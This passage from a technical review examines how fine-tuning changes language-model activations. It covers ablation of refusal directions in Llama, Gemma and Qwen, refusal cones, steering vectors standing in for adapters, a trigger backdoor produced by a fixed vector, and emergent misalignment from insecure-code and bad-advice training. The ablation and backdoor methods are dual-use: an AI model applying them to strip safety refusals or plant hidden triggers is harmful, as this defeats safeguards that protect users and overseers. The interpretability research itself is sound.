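With 50 inputs, a shift with a thousand dimensions would look only slightly more complex than one with a hundred. Chun and colleagues correct the error by averaging only over products of different inputs, which leaves out the terms that cause it. In tests on a language model's activations, the corrected estimate changed little with sample size. The correction applies only to the participation ratio. For other measures, such as the number of directions that hold 95% of the squared size, a researcher can keep adding inputs until the result stops rising.

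Nakamura counted the directions with 50, 100 and 200 prompts. The counts were 9, 16 and 17 at one middle layer of Llama, and 12, 22 and 24 at one of Gemma, so they had nearly levelled off by 200 prompts. The counts for Qwen's later layers are less certain. Drawing 200 prompts at random with replacement, which leaves about 126 different ones, lowered the count at layer 24 from 49 to about 36. Nakamura also didn't test different numbers of prompts after subtracting the mean. The counts of 76 to 80 found that way are already a large fraction of the maximum of 199, and they might well rise with more prompts.

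### Harmless text and unrelated concepts

Even if the rank stays low with more prompts, it may have little to do with the behaviour. The shifts on harmless questions were also low-rank, though in Llama and Gemma their rank was higher than on harmful requests. Nakamura also compared concepts unrelated to safety (English versus French, and questions versus statements) and found effective ranks of about 32 to 35 in Llama and 31 to 37 in Gemma. The safety shift's effective rank was lower by a factor of only 2.7 in Llama and 1.9 in Gemma.

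This is expected if models represent many concepts as directions, because the differences between inputs that have a property and inputs that lack it will then lie mostly near one line, whether the property is harmfulness or being in French. A low rank is consistent with alignment having changed something simple, but an ordinary difference between two kinds of text could also produce it.

Two shifts can also have the same effective rank even though the behaviour depends on their main directions to very different degrees. Nakamura trained small networks with 128 hidden units to follow a safety rule on some of their inputs, with a penalty that pushed up the rank of the shift. Two penalty strengths gave the same effective rank, about 40% of the maximum. After Nakamura removed the 40 strongest directions, one network still followed the rule on every test input, while the other followed it on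 only 10%.

### Ablation curves

Let U_k have orthonormal columns, the k strongest directions of the shift matrix. Ablating them replaces each activation h with h − U_k U_kᵀ h. The researcher repeats this for a range of k values, measures the behaviour on new prompts each time, and compares the results with those from ablating random subspaces of the same dimension. A plot of the behaviour against k shows how many directions the researcher must remove before the behaviour disappears.

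Nakamura ablated directions of the matched-format shifts in a band of middle layers, from 45% to 70% of the model's depth, and counted refusals on 100 new harmful requests. Ablating three directions lowered the refusal rate from 0.99 to 0.00 in Gemma and from 0.96 to 0.54 in Qwen, but only from 0.97 to 0.80 in Llama. Ablating random subspaces of the same size left the rate between 0.94 and 0.99. In Gemma, ablating a single direction was enough to bring refusals close to zero, while in the other two models refusals fell more gradually as more directions were ablated.

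| Directions ablated | Qwen refusal rate | Llama refusal rate | Llama, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Most refusals disappeared after removing one direction in Gemma, about ten in Qwen and about twenty in Llama. The effective rank of the shift followed the opposite order, at 17 in Gemma, 16 in Qwen and 12 in Llama. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a lower effective rank does not mean that fewer directions control the behaviour.

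### Why the strongest direction may not matter most

Ablating Llama's directions one at a time gave refusal rates of 0.84 for the first, 0.99 for the second, and 0.94 for each of the third, fourth and fifth. The second direction accounts for more of the shift than the three that follow it, yet removing it did not lower the refusal rate.

A singular value measures how far the activations moved along a direction, but the effect on behaviour also depends on how sensitive the later layers are to that direction. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations by 10 along one direction and by 1 along another, and the later layers are a thousand times as sensitive to the second. The second direction then has a hundred times as much effect on the output, even though the first accounts for 99% of the squared size of the shift. The strongest direction of a shift matrix may also mostly reflect the average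 shift across prompts. In Nakamura's models, this average was largely the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so there is little reason to expect such a direction to be specific to refusal.

The effects of several ablations are not additive, because the later layers are non-linear. Llama's refusal rate fell to 0.80 with three directions ablated and rose again to 0.92 with five. Nakamura suggests that several directions support refusal redundantly, but notes that other explanations are possible. One may be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals, 0.71 to 0.87 and 0.85 to 0.96, overlap slightly.

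The same caution applies when comparing layers. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), a case study of one small family of OLMo models, notes that a layer whose refusal direction has little effect on behaviour can have a higher stable rank than a layer that affects refusal strongly.

### What an ablation removes, and what to compare it with

Ablation removes more than the shift. If the base model's activation has a component of 8 along some direction and the aligned model's has 10, fine-tuning moved it by 2, but ablation changes it by 10. The behaviour might then disappear because the model has lost something it had before fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by running both models in parallel and replacing the fine-tuned model's component with the base model's. In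 the example, this changes the activation by 2 and leaves the original 8 in place.

Random directions are a weak control because the later layers may hardly respond to them. Changing a random direction would then have little effect, whatever the direction under test does. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace from Gemma's 3,584-dimensional residual stream also removes, on average, less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length. Minder and colleagues instead used the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens, since the model itself produces such differences. Nakamura's comparison with random subspaces shows that removing just any few directions doesn't stop refusal, but it doesn't rule out that removing other directions the model uses heavily would also stop it.

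A damaged model can also seem to have stopped refusing. Nakamura counted refusals by searching for 15 key phrases, so an incoherent answer would count as a non-refusal. A language model used as a judge agreed with this method on 150 answers from Llama, but the check did not cover Gemma, where refusals disappeared completely. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) counted an ablation as successful only if the answer was coherent and no longer a refusal. This was useful for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where ablating three or five directions began to make the answers less coherent.

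They also give two conditions for a behaviour to have t dimensions of control. Each further direction up to t should improve control or at least not weaken it, and directions beyond t should make little difference. Both conditions must hold when the directions are added and when they are ablated. By this definition, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

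The Llama result seems to conflict with Nakamura's, in which refusals in the same model persisted until about twenty directions were removed, probably because the two studies ablated different directions. Nakamura took them from the difference between the aligned and base models. Wang and colleagues took them from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts within the aligned model, which is a more direct way to find what separates refused requests from answered ones. The number of directions needed therefore depends partly on the method used to find them, and having to remove many may only mean that the method ranked the useful ones badly.

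The number of directions also depends on how the behaviour is defined. Wang and colleagues studied refusals of harmless requests by models told to refuse everything. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals, and the directions for refusing harmful requests did not fully account for them. So the claim that refusal is one direction may hold for safety refusals but not for refusals in general.

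### Cones of refusal directions

More than one direction can control the same behaviour. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of computing them from activations. They trained a direction so that adding it made a model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it stopped refusals of harmful ones and left other answers unchanged. They then extended the search to whole regions called *concept cones*. A cone with perpendicular basis vectors b₁, …, b_N contains every combination

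λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

and the aim was for every direction in the cone to control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Control became less reliable as the dimension rose, particularly in the smaller Qwen models.

Each direction in a five-dimensional cone is supposed to stop refusals when ablated alone, so a researcher shouldn't have to ablate five. The cone's dimension measures how many different directions work. The result is therefore compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, who measured how many directions are needed and also found that several distinct directions gave similar control over safety refusals.

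A refusal cone also doesn't necessarily mean that refusal consists of several features. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two entries of its activation exceeds 1.5, and a harmful request gives the entries (1, 1). Ablating either entry's direction, or any direction between the two, leaves a sum of at most 1, so the model answers. Adding any of these directions raises the sum, which moves the model toward refusing. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though refusal depends only on the sum.

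Wollschläger and colleagues looked for evidence of separate mechanisms. They first showed that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because ablating one could weaken the other in later layers. They then found several directions that passed a stricter test, in which ablating one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed refusal further, and ablating four or more suppressed it more than ablating the usual refusal direction did.

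This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cone alone, but the two-entry model could produce much the same results. Ablating one entry doesn't change the other, and a request that gives (2, 2) is still refused until both are ablated. The search also used the same target answers for every direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

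### What the average shift reveals after narrow fine-tuning

Subtracting the mean shift can discard the most informative part of the data. Minder and colleagues averaged the shifts at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens, over 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They studied 33 models fine-tuned from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on false facts, some on harmful advice that caused emergent misalignment, and some on a game of hiding a secret word.

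To interpret an average shift, the researchers inserted it into the model's activations while the model processed an unrelated prompt, and looked at which words the model predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning. The relevant words included "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice.

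They also gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With these results and five test prompts, the agent identified the general aim for 91% of the models. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Another language model graded both agents' answers, which adds some noise, but the gap is large.

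When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the average shift with the base model's, three models trained on false facts became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time.

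Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, and when there was as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, the agents no longer identified the aim reliably. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat model, left little or no readable trace. Yet Nakamura also found a large shared shift in broadly aligned models. A dominant mean direction can therefore result from either narrow or broad training, and we can't tell from its size alone whether it carries information about the subject of the training. Findings from narrowly fine-tuned models may also exaggerate how simple the effects of ordinary training are.

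### Checking a claim that misalignment is low-dimensional

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a model that processes images and text, on about 1,500 examples of racist remarks about photographs of faces. The model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They analysed its activations and concluded that misalignment lies in a "remarkably low-dimensional subspace", because ten components hold 60% to 70% of the information.

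They collected activations from both the base and the fine-tuned model, but their formula shows that they computed the singular values of the fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned responses, not of the activation shift. Those activations contain everything the model represents at that point, including the topic, grammar and format of the answer, as well as whatever fine-tuning changed.

The main directions of the fine-tuned activations can be very different from those of the shift. Suppose the base model's activation is always (10, 0, 0) and fine-tuning shifts it by (0, ±1, ±1), with all four combinations of signs equally common. The first direction accounts for 98% of the squared size of the fine-tuned activations, but fine-tuning changed nothing along it. The shift is spread evenly over the other two directions. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in a real model, where directions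 taken from the shift predicted refusal but directions taken from the fine-tuned model's own activations did not.

The paper also gives no baseline for the 60% to 70%. The same calculation on the base model's activations, or on harmless answers from the fine-tuned model, might have given a similar figure. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that ordinary activations were at least this concentrated in the middle layers of some models. Gulati and Raval also don't state whether they subtracted the mean, and doing so could change the result considerably. Sample size is less of a concern, since they report using 2,560 samples.

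Their other results give further reason for doubt. The activations were similarly concentrated at every adapter rank they tried, although the average misalignment score on questions about images rose from 39 out of 100 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256. The concentration may therefore reflect something other than misalignment. In the part of the model that processes images, fewer than five components held most of the information, compared with 10 to 15 in the language part. This difference could be due to how the activations of the two parts normally vary.

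They did use the actual shift when they tried to repair the model. They subtracted a multiple of the average difference between the fine-tuned and base activations, which lowered the misalignment score from 71 to 50 at best. This suggests that the average shift contributes to the behaviour, but it isn't evidence that ten directions contain the rest.

The decomposition supports only the narrower claim that ten directions hold 60% to 70% of the squared size of the fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned responses. Misalignment in this model may still be low-dimensional, and Gulati and Raval already have the paired activations needed to test this. They could subtract one set from the other, compare the spectrum of the differences with the spectrum for harmless answers, and plot the misalignment score as they replace the activations along more and more of the main directions with the base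 model's values.

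## Replacing the update with a single added vector

Ablation tests whether a fine-tuned model depends on a direction. The reverse experiment adds a fixed vector to the original model's activations without changing its weights. If the model then behaves like the fine-tuned one, a single direction is enough to produce the behaviour, even if the weight update had a high rank. Such vectors have reproduced much of the effect of rank-64 adapters and even of full fine-tuning. However, part of the effect is often missing, and very different vectors can have the same effect.

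### How to run a substitution test

A researcher can extract the vector from the fine-tuned model or train a new one. To extract it, they take the average shift in activations between the original and fine-tuned models at one layer, or the strongest direction of the matrix of shifts. They can instead freeze the original weights and fit a vector to the fine-tuning data by gradient descent. This usually doesn't involve the fine-tuned model, so a trained vector is weaker evidence of what fine-tuning did.

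The researcher then compares the original model, the fine-tuned model and the original model with the vector. The comparison should include inputs like the training data, new inputs that test how the behaviour generalises, and unrelated tasks that would reveal side effects. If S is the score on one of these tests, the share of the gain that the vector recovers is

(S_vector − S_original) / (S_fine-tuned − S_original).

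If the original model scores 30%, the fine-tuned model 90%, and the original model with the added vector 78%, the vector recovers 48 of the 60 percentage points gained by fine-tuning, or 80%. A random vector of the same length should recover almost none of that gain.

If the vector passes, one direction is sufficient for the tested behaviour at that layer and those token positions. Other directions might also work, and the fine-tuned model may not rely on this one. A failure is harder to interpret, because the vector may have had the wrong direction or strength, or been added at the wrong layer. In the text-rendering experiment by Meral and colleagues, for example, fitted vectors recovered far more of the improvement than the average shift did. If trained vectors fail at every layer and an adapter succeeds, the behaviour more plausibly needs several directions or a shift that varies with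 the input.

### One direction from a rank-64 adapter

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 12B using four tasks. Out-of-context reasoning is when a model draws a conclusion from its training data that no single example states.

| Task | Training examples | Test | Position of the trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Choices between a risky and a safe option, always decided the same way | Describe its own attitude to risk | Last token before the answer |
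| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a code name | Describe the function in words or code | Code-name tokens |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a city with a code name | Identify the city and answer questions about it | Code-name tokens |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Report that it has a backdoor | Last token before the answer |

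The experiments used rank-64 adapters either on the MLP matrices of every layer or on the down-projection of a single layer. The best single-layer adapter generalised at least as well as the all-layer adapters on every task except the backdoor task. On the functions and locations tasks, the all-layer adapters hardly generalised, probably because they overfitted.

To see what a single-layer adapter added, the researchers recorded its output at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors. On the three tasks other than the backdoor, almost all the pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter's output on these texts therefore lay almost entirely along one direction, though it could have spanned 64.

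This is good evidence that the shifts lie along a single line, but weaker evidence that they are a constant vector. Absolute cosine similarity ignores both size and sign, so it would treat the shifts b, 5b and −b as identical. Forty tokens from two passages are a small sample, but because the passages are so different, the agreement is less likely to reflect only similar inputs.

The researchers therefore extracted a constant vector from the adapter's outputs, using either their first principal component or their average after scaling each to length one. They set the vector's length to the average size of the adapter's output along that direction. For the function 3x + 2, these vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well.

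Some of the extracted vectors were easy to interpret. The vector for safe choices was most similar to the output directions of words such as "cautious" and "lowering", and of words for reduction in several other languages. The vector for Tokyo did not match any recognisable set of words.

Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or exceeding the adapters on the risk, functions and locations tests. However, the researchers chose in advance where the functions and locations vectors would apply, adding them only at the code-name tokens. An adapter acts at every token and has to learn any such selectivity.

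In Gemma 3, the trained vector is added before a step that normalises the MLP's output, so even a constant vector doesn't produce a constant shift in the residual stream.

### A backdoor from a vector added to every prompt

Wang and colleagues trained a fixed vector that produces the backdoor behaviour, although the task seems to need an input-dependent update because the model has to choose the risky option only when the trigger is present. They added the vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model made the right choice on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind.

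Attention could produce this result. The vector changes the last token's query, which determines how strongly that token attends to each earlier one. Suppose the last token attends to ten ordinary tokens and one trigger token, all with a score of 0, so that the trigger gets 9% of the attention. If the new query raises the trigger's score to 5 and leaves the others at 0, the trigger's share becomes

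e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10) ≈ 94%.

If the value vector that the head copies from the trigger points towards risky choices, the model becomes more likely to choose the risky option. Without the trigger, the attention scores and the head's output do not change. The added vector is the same for every prompt, but it has a large effect only on prompts that contain a matching key. One fixed direction can therefore be enough for a conditional behaviour, because the later layers make its effect depend on the trigger.

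Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by copying the last token's queries from the original model into the steered one. When they did this at every layer, the backdoor stopped working. This suggests that the changed queries are necessary, but it doesn't identify the attention head responsible or show that the trigger's values carry a risk direction. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. How much the queries matter also depends on the behaviour, since Cheng and colleagues could freeze all attention scores with little loss when steering refusal.

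On the test of whether the model could report having a backdoor, both the vector and the adapters scored below the original model. Because the adapters also failed, this result doesn't show that reporting a backdoor requires more than one direction.

### Why different training runs find different vectors

Different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function with five random seeds and found low cosine similarities between them. The trained vectors were also unlike the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real function or city minus the activation for its code name, although this difference also worked well in early layers.

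In an earlier account of the risk experiment, Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2025), in *Interim Research Report*, found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between a trained vector and the one an adapter had learned. This is far higher than random vectors would typically have in a space of thousands of dimensions, but only a quarter of either vector's squared length lies along the other.

One reason may be how training started. Wang and colleagues began with a random vector of length one and didn't use weight decay, which would have shrunk the parts that training had no use for. In a high-dimensional space, two random starts are almost perpendicular. If training adds the same useful vector of length 0.5 to both, the final cosine similarity is about

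0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2.

The two runs would seem to have found different solutions even though they had learned the same thing. Subtracting the starting vectors before the comparison, or starting every run at zero, would test whether the starting vectors explain the apparent difference.

The vectors could also differ in directions that have little effect on the later layers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes this argument formally. If J(x), the Jacobian of the later layers, maps some vector v₀ to zero, then adding v₀ to a steering vector does not change the output to first order. For this to hold for a whole behaviour, J(x) must map v₀ to zero on every relevant prompt, even though J(x) changes from prompt to prompt.

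The paper's experiments provide less support than its conclusion suggests. For five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, adding random perpendicular directions to a steering vector made a negligible difference on average. But the original vector was still fully present, so this shows only that steering tolerates some noise. The paper also compared vectors extracted by two methods. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting trait scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. However, two vectors that both have little effect would also give similar scores. This is a particular concern for the pair with a similarity of −0.54, since to first order their effects should be partly opposite.

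Some directions work better than others. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematics. At each of two middle layers, they then trained a replacement perpendicular to the original vector, and neither replacement performed as well. More than one direction is therefore useful, but not every direction that training could reach.

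### One vector per layer for mathematical reasoning

A vector added at every token acts as a bias, so researchers call this training *bias-only adaptation*. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), the same research group trained one vector per layer in four models with reinforcement learning on maths problems. They compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and rank-4 adapters. The table shows how models trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scored on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set.

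| Model | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: full fine-tuning | GSM8K: vectors | Gain recovered on GSM8K | Gain recovered on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 94% | 120% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 88% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 92% | 137% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% | 113% |

These results are impressive for a method that leaves every original weight unchanged. But Llama-3.1-8B received 32 vectors, one for each layer, so the results don't reduce reasoning to a single direction. Models with added vectors also scored lower than fully fine-tuned models in ten of the 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, by as much as 6.9 percentage points.

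Rank-4 adapters reduced each of the seven gaps of more than five points to about three points or less. The researchers attribute this to the adapters' finer control over what they add to the residual stream, which can vary with the input. But the adapters also had more trainable parameters and could write to more directions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of varying the added vector with the input.

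On MATH, three of the four models had recovered shares above 100%. They did better with vectors than with full fine-tuning, so the two methods had not produced the same change. The researchers suggest that training so few parameters prevented overfitting. They tried few training settings, so full fine-tuning might have improved with better ones.

They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the model already has. This depends on their working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. The backdoor result complicates that assumption, because there the vector produced a new conditional habit from existing parts. Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format. The reward required the correct answer inside a marked box, and a base model that scores 0.6% may often be able to solve the problem but not put the answer in the box.

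In the later experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the original model averaged 14.3% on six maths benchmarks. Full fine-tuning raised the average to 43.8%, and adding a vector in every layer raised it to 42.9%. A single vector at the best layer reached 40.1%, or 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The original model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling at random, so over a third of the gain could come from making the model's choices less random.

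### Weight changes and activation changes in a gated MLP

Adila and colleagues asked which weight changes an added vector could imitate. A gated MLP with input h outputs W_d m, where m = φ(g) ⊙ u, g = W_g h and u = W_u h. If a small vector δ is added to h, the output changes to first order by

W_d[(φ′(g) ⊙ u) ⊙ W_g δ + φ(g) ⊙ W_u δ].

If fine-tuning instead makes small changes to the three weight matrices, the output changes by

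ΔW_d m + W_d[(φ′(g) ⊙ u) ⊙ ΔW_g h + φ(g) ⊙ ΔW_u h].

The two bracketed expressions have the same form. Steering matches the gate and up-projection updates if W_g δ = ΔW_g h and W_u δ = ΔW_u h, but a fixed δ can satisfy these equations only when neither ΔW_g h nor ΔW_u h varies with the input. The second formula also includes ΔW_d m, the direct effect of changing the down-projection.

*Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a blog post by Adila and Cooper on the same work, explains why steering before the MLP generally cannot reproduce this term. Everything δ adds to the MLP's output has to pass through the old W_d. For example, if both columns of W_d are multiples of (1, 0), updating W_d can give the MLP's output a component along (0, 1), but adding a vector before the MLP cannot.

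This obstacle is usually weaker in real models, because W_d typically has more columns than rows and its outputs may therefore cover every direction. A different δ for each token could then reproduce the missing term to first order. The required δ generally varies between tokens, however, so a single fixed δ generally can't do this for all of them.

A vector added after the MLP can supply the missing term directly. If ΔW_d has rank one, a fixed vector matches this term if and only if the update changes the MLP's output by the same amount for every input. Like the formulas in *First-Order Steering*, this comparison is reliable only for small changes.

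Adila and colleagues recommend steering even later, after the layer has added the MLP's output to the residual stream. In a Llama model, the MLP supplied only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's total output, and an adapter placed after the addition can respond to the rest as well. This helps only adapters whose output depends on the input. In a standard layer, a fixed vector has the same effect whether it is added just before or just after that point, because the sum is the same.

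### What fixed vectors miss on six benchmarks

In Adila and colleagues' main result, rank-8 activation adapters in every layer came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. The vector these adapters add depends on the activation, so their success doesn't show that fixed vectors are enough. They also tested one fixed vector per layer, as well as rank-one adapters, which add a vector in one fixed direction per layer but vary its size with the input. The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning on six question-answering, maths and list-processing benchmarks.

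| Model | Fixed vectors | Rank-one activation adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 points | −0.9 points |

Fixed vectors did fairly well on average, and letting their strength vary helped in three of the four models. The gaps were much larger on some tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma scored 74.2% with fixed vectors and 83.3% with full fine-tuning. Rank-one adapters, which let the strength vary, closed almost all of that gap, scoring 83.1%.

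On ListOps, which requires a model to evaluate long nested operations on lists, Qwen scored 65.3% with fixed vectors and 63.6% with rank-one adapters, compared with 77.1% with full fine-tuning. Rank-8 adapters reached 74.0%, which suggests that this task benefits from several directions per layer.

Matching scores can also be weak evidence that the vectors reproduce what fine-tuning taught the model. On Winogrande, where the model chooses between two answers, Gemma scored 51.4% both with fixed vectors and after full fine-tuning. Guessing would give about 50%, so there was hardly any learned behaviour to reproduce. The comparison also lists differences from full fine-tuning without the original models' scores, so it doesn't show what share of each gain the vectors recovered. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study side effects comprehensively, so that part of the substitution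 test remains largely undone.

### From matching scores to a mechanism

A vector that matches the fine-tuned model on every benchmark shows only that a low-dimensional change can produce those scores. Fine-tuning may have produced them in another way. For example, the vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on its own, raised the average maths score to 29.4%, achieving about half of the gain from full fine-tuning. No layers follow it, so it can act only by directly changing the probabilities of the next token.

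*Small Vectors, Big Effects* traces most of this gain to the first word of the answer. The vector made the model much more likely to begin with "To". When the researchers instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, the original model improved by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. This does not show that full fine-tuning mainly taught the model to begin with "To".

Vectors in earlier layers worked differently. The vector in the second-to-last layer acted mainly through the final MLP and also encouraged words related to calculation. Vectors in earlier layers caused shifts almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers, even where both gave similar scores. Each vector was a sufficient intervention, so sufficiency alone can't show which one corresponds to fine-tuning.

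Adila and Cooper provide more direct evidence that a substitute can differ internally from the model it imitates. They found that the activation shifts between original and fully fine-tuned models were close to low-rank. When they replaced these shifts with the best linear function of the original activations, the output probabilities were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as those of ReFT, an existing steering method, and often further. Yet linear adapters trained directly on the tasks came close to full fine-tuning in accuracy. The adapters probably reached similar scores without making the same internal changes, although the first comparison used output probabilities and the second used accuracy.

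Wang and colleagues argue reasonably that adapter training and vector training share a mechanism in their case. They propose that Gemma already represents concepts such as caution, that many of its circuits use these representations, and that both kinds of training activate them. This would explain why training on choices also changes how a model describes itself. Their evidence is stronger than scores alone because they also examined the adapter's shifts and found that these lie nearly along one direction. The low similarity between trained vectors makes it less certain that every run activates the same representation in the same way.

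To test whether the fine-tuned model uses a given vector, a researcher can check that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations along that vector, then replace their component in that direction with the original model's. If the behaviour remains, the fine-tuned model has another way to produce it. The researcher should also compare the two models' answers question by question, because if two models each score 80%, one can be right where the other is wrong on up to 40% of the questions.

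## A worked case: emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Researchers have studied it in the weights, in the activations and through interventions, so it is a good case for comparing the three kinds of dimensionality. In the Qwen2.5 family of open-weight models, both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning can cause it, and one direction in the activations accounts for part of it. Most of the evidence comes from Drake and Eberstadt, who varied the training data, the rank of the update and the size of the model.

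### The training data and the scoring

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 with a set of 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contains security flaws. The answers don't mention the flaws, which include openings for database attacks and overly permissive file settings. A control set answers the same requests with safe code. Drake and Eberstadt used both sets, as well as 7,049 obviously harmful answers to health questions, which Turner and colleagues had released with a matching set of good answers.

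After training, each model answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, 100 times each. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Misalignment rates are shares of all answers, including incoherent ones, so a model that becomes incoherent gets a lower rate. The judge model's classifications matched those of GPT-4o, the judge in the original work, on 97.8% of 678 answers.

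Nadaf applied the same two thresholds but used more questions, a different judge and a different way of averaging. The two studies' rates are therefore not directly comparable, and it is safer to compare each rate with the controls from its own study.

### Insecure code: less misalignment at higher ranks

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with adapters of four ranks.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers |
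|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave only 0.3%. Models trained on code often answer in code, which could lower the rates in the middle column, but the rates in the last column, which exclude those answers, also fall. So in this case a broad change in behaviour did not need a high-rank update, and full fine-tuning, which puts no limit on the rank, hardly produced the change.

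The rank-1 model still had 448 write directions, from seven adapters in each of its 64 layers, so its result doesn't show that the behaviour depends on a single direction.

The trend is also less certain than it looks in the table, because Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model at each rank. At rank 32, another run gave 4.75%, and their main comparison, which used several seeds, gave 3.4%, so differences of one or two percentage points between neighbouring ranks mean little. A change in scaling may also account for part of the trend. The adapters multiply BA by α/√r, and Drake and Eberstadt give α only for rank 32, where it was 64. If α was 64 at every rank, the multiplier fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64. The difference between rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning is better established, since it appeared with four training seeds.

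The trend did not appear in smaller models. With 7 or 14 billion parameters, the rate was about 2% or less at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. In a small replication on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the researchers trained an adapter on one layer at a time and saw the opposite trend, with misalignment generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4. The two results may not conflict, because an adapter on one layer has much less freedom than adapters throughout the model, but they show that lower ranks do not always cause more misalignment.

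Drake and Eberstadt explain their trend by proposing that a low-rank update may have too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. Training would then strengthen a general tendency towards harmful behaviour that the model already represents, because this also makes insecure code more likely. An update with more capacity would not have to rely on that tendency.

To test this, they moved the original model's activations along a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers, and measured the slope of the training loss. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero for a random direction, so moving towards misalignment made the insecure code easier to predict. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004. This fits their explanation, but the original model's slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the effect was not specific to insecure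 code.

They also tested whether full fine-tuning avoided broad misalignment only because it changed the weights more. They repeated the fine-tuning with increasing penalties on the distance from the original weights. The rate of misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, although the stronger penalties stopped the model from writing insecure code. Making the update smaller was therefore not enough to produce broad misalignment.

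### Medical advice: truncating a high-rank update

Full fine-tuning had a much larger effect with the medical data. About 22% of the 32B model's answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. The rates were 13.9% after training on risky investment advice and 6.4% after training on harmful extreme sports advice. The sports advice was the most openly harmful of the sets by a separate rating, so more openly harmful training text did not always produce more misalignment.

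Drake and Eberstadt then used *rank truncation* to see how the behaviour depended on the strongest directions of the medical update. The singular value decomposition writes the update to each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

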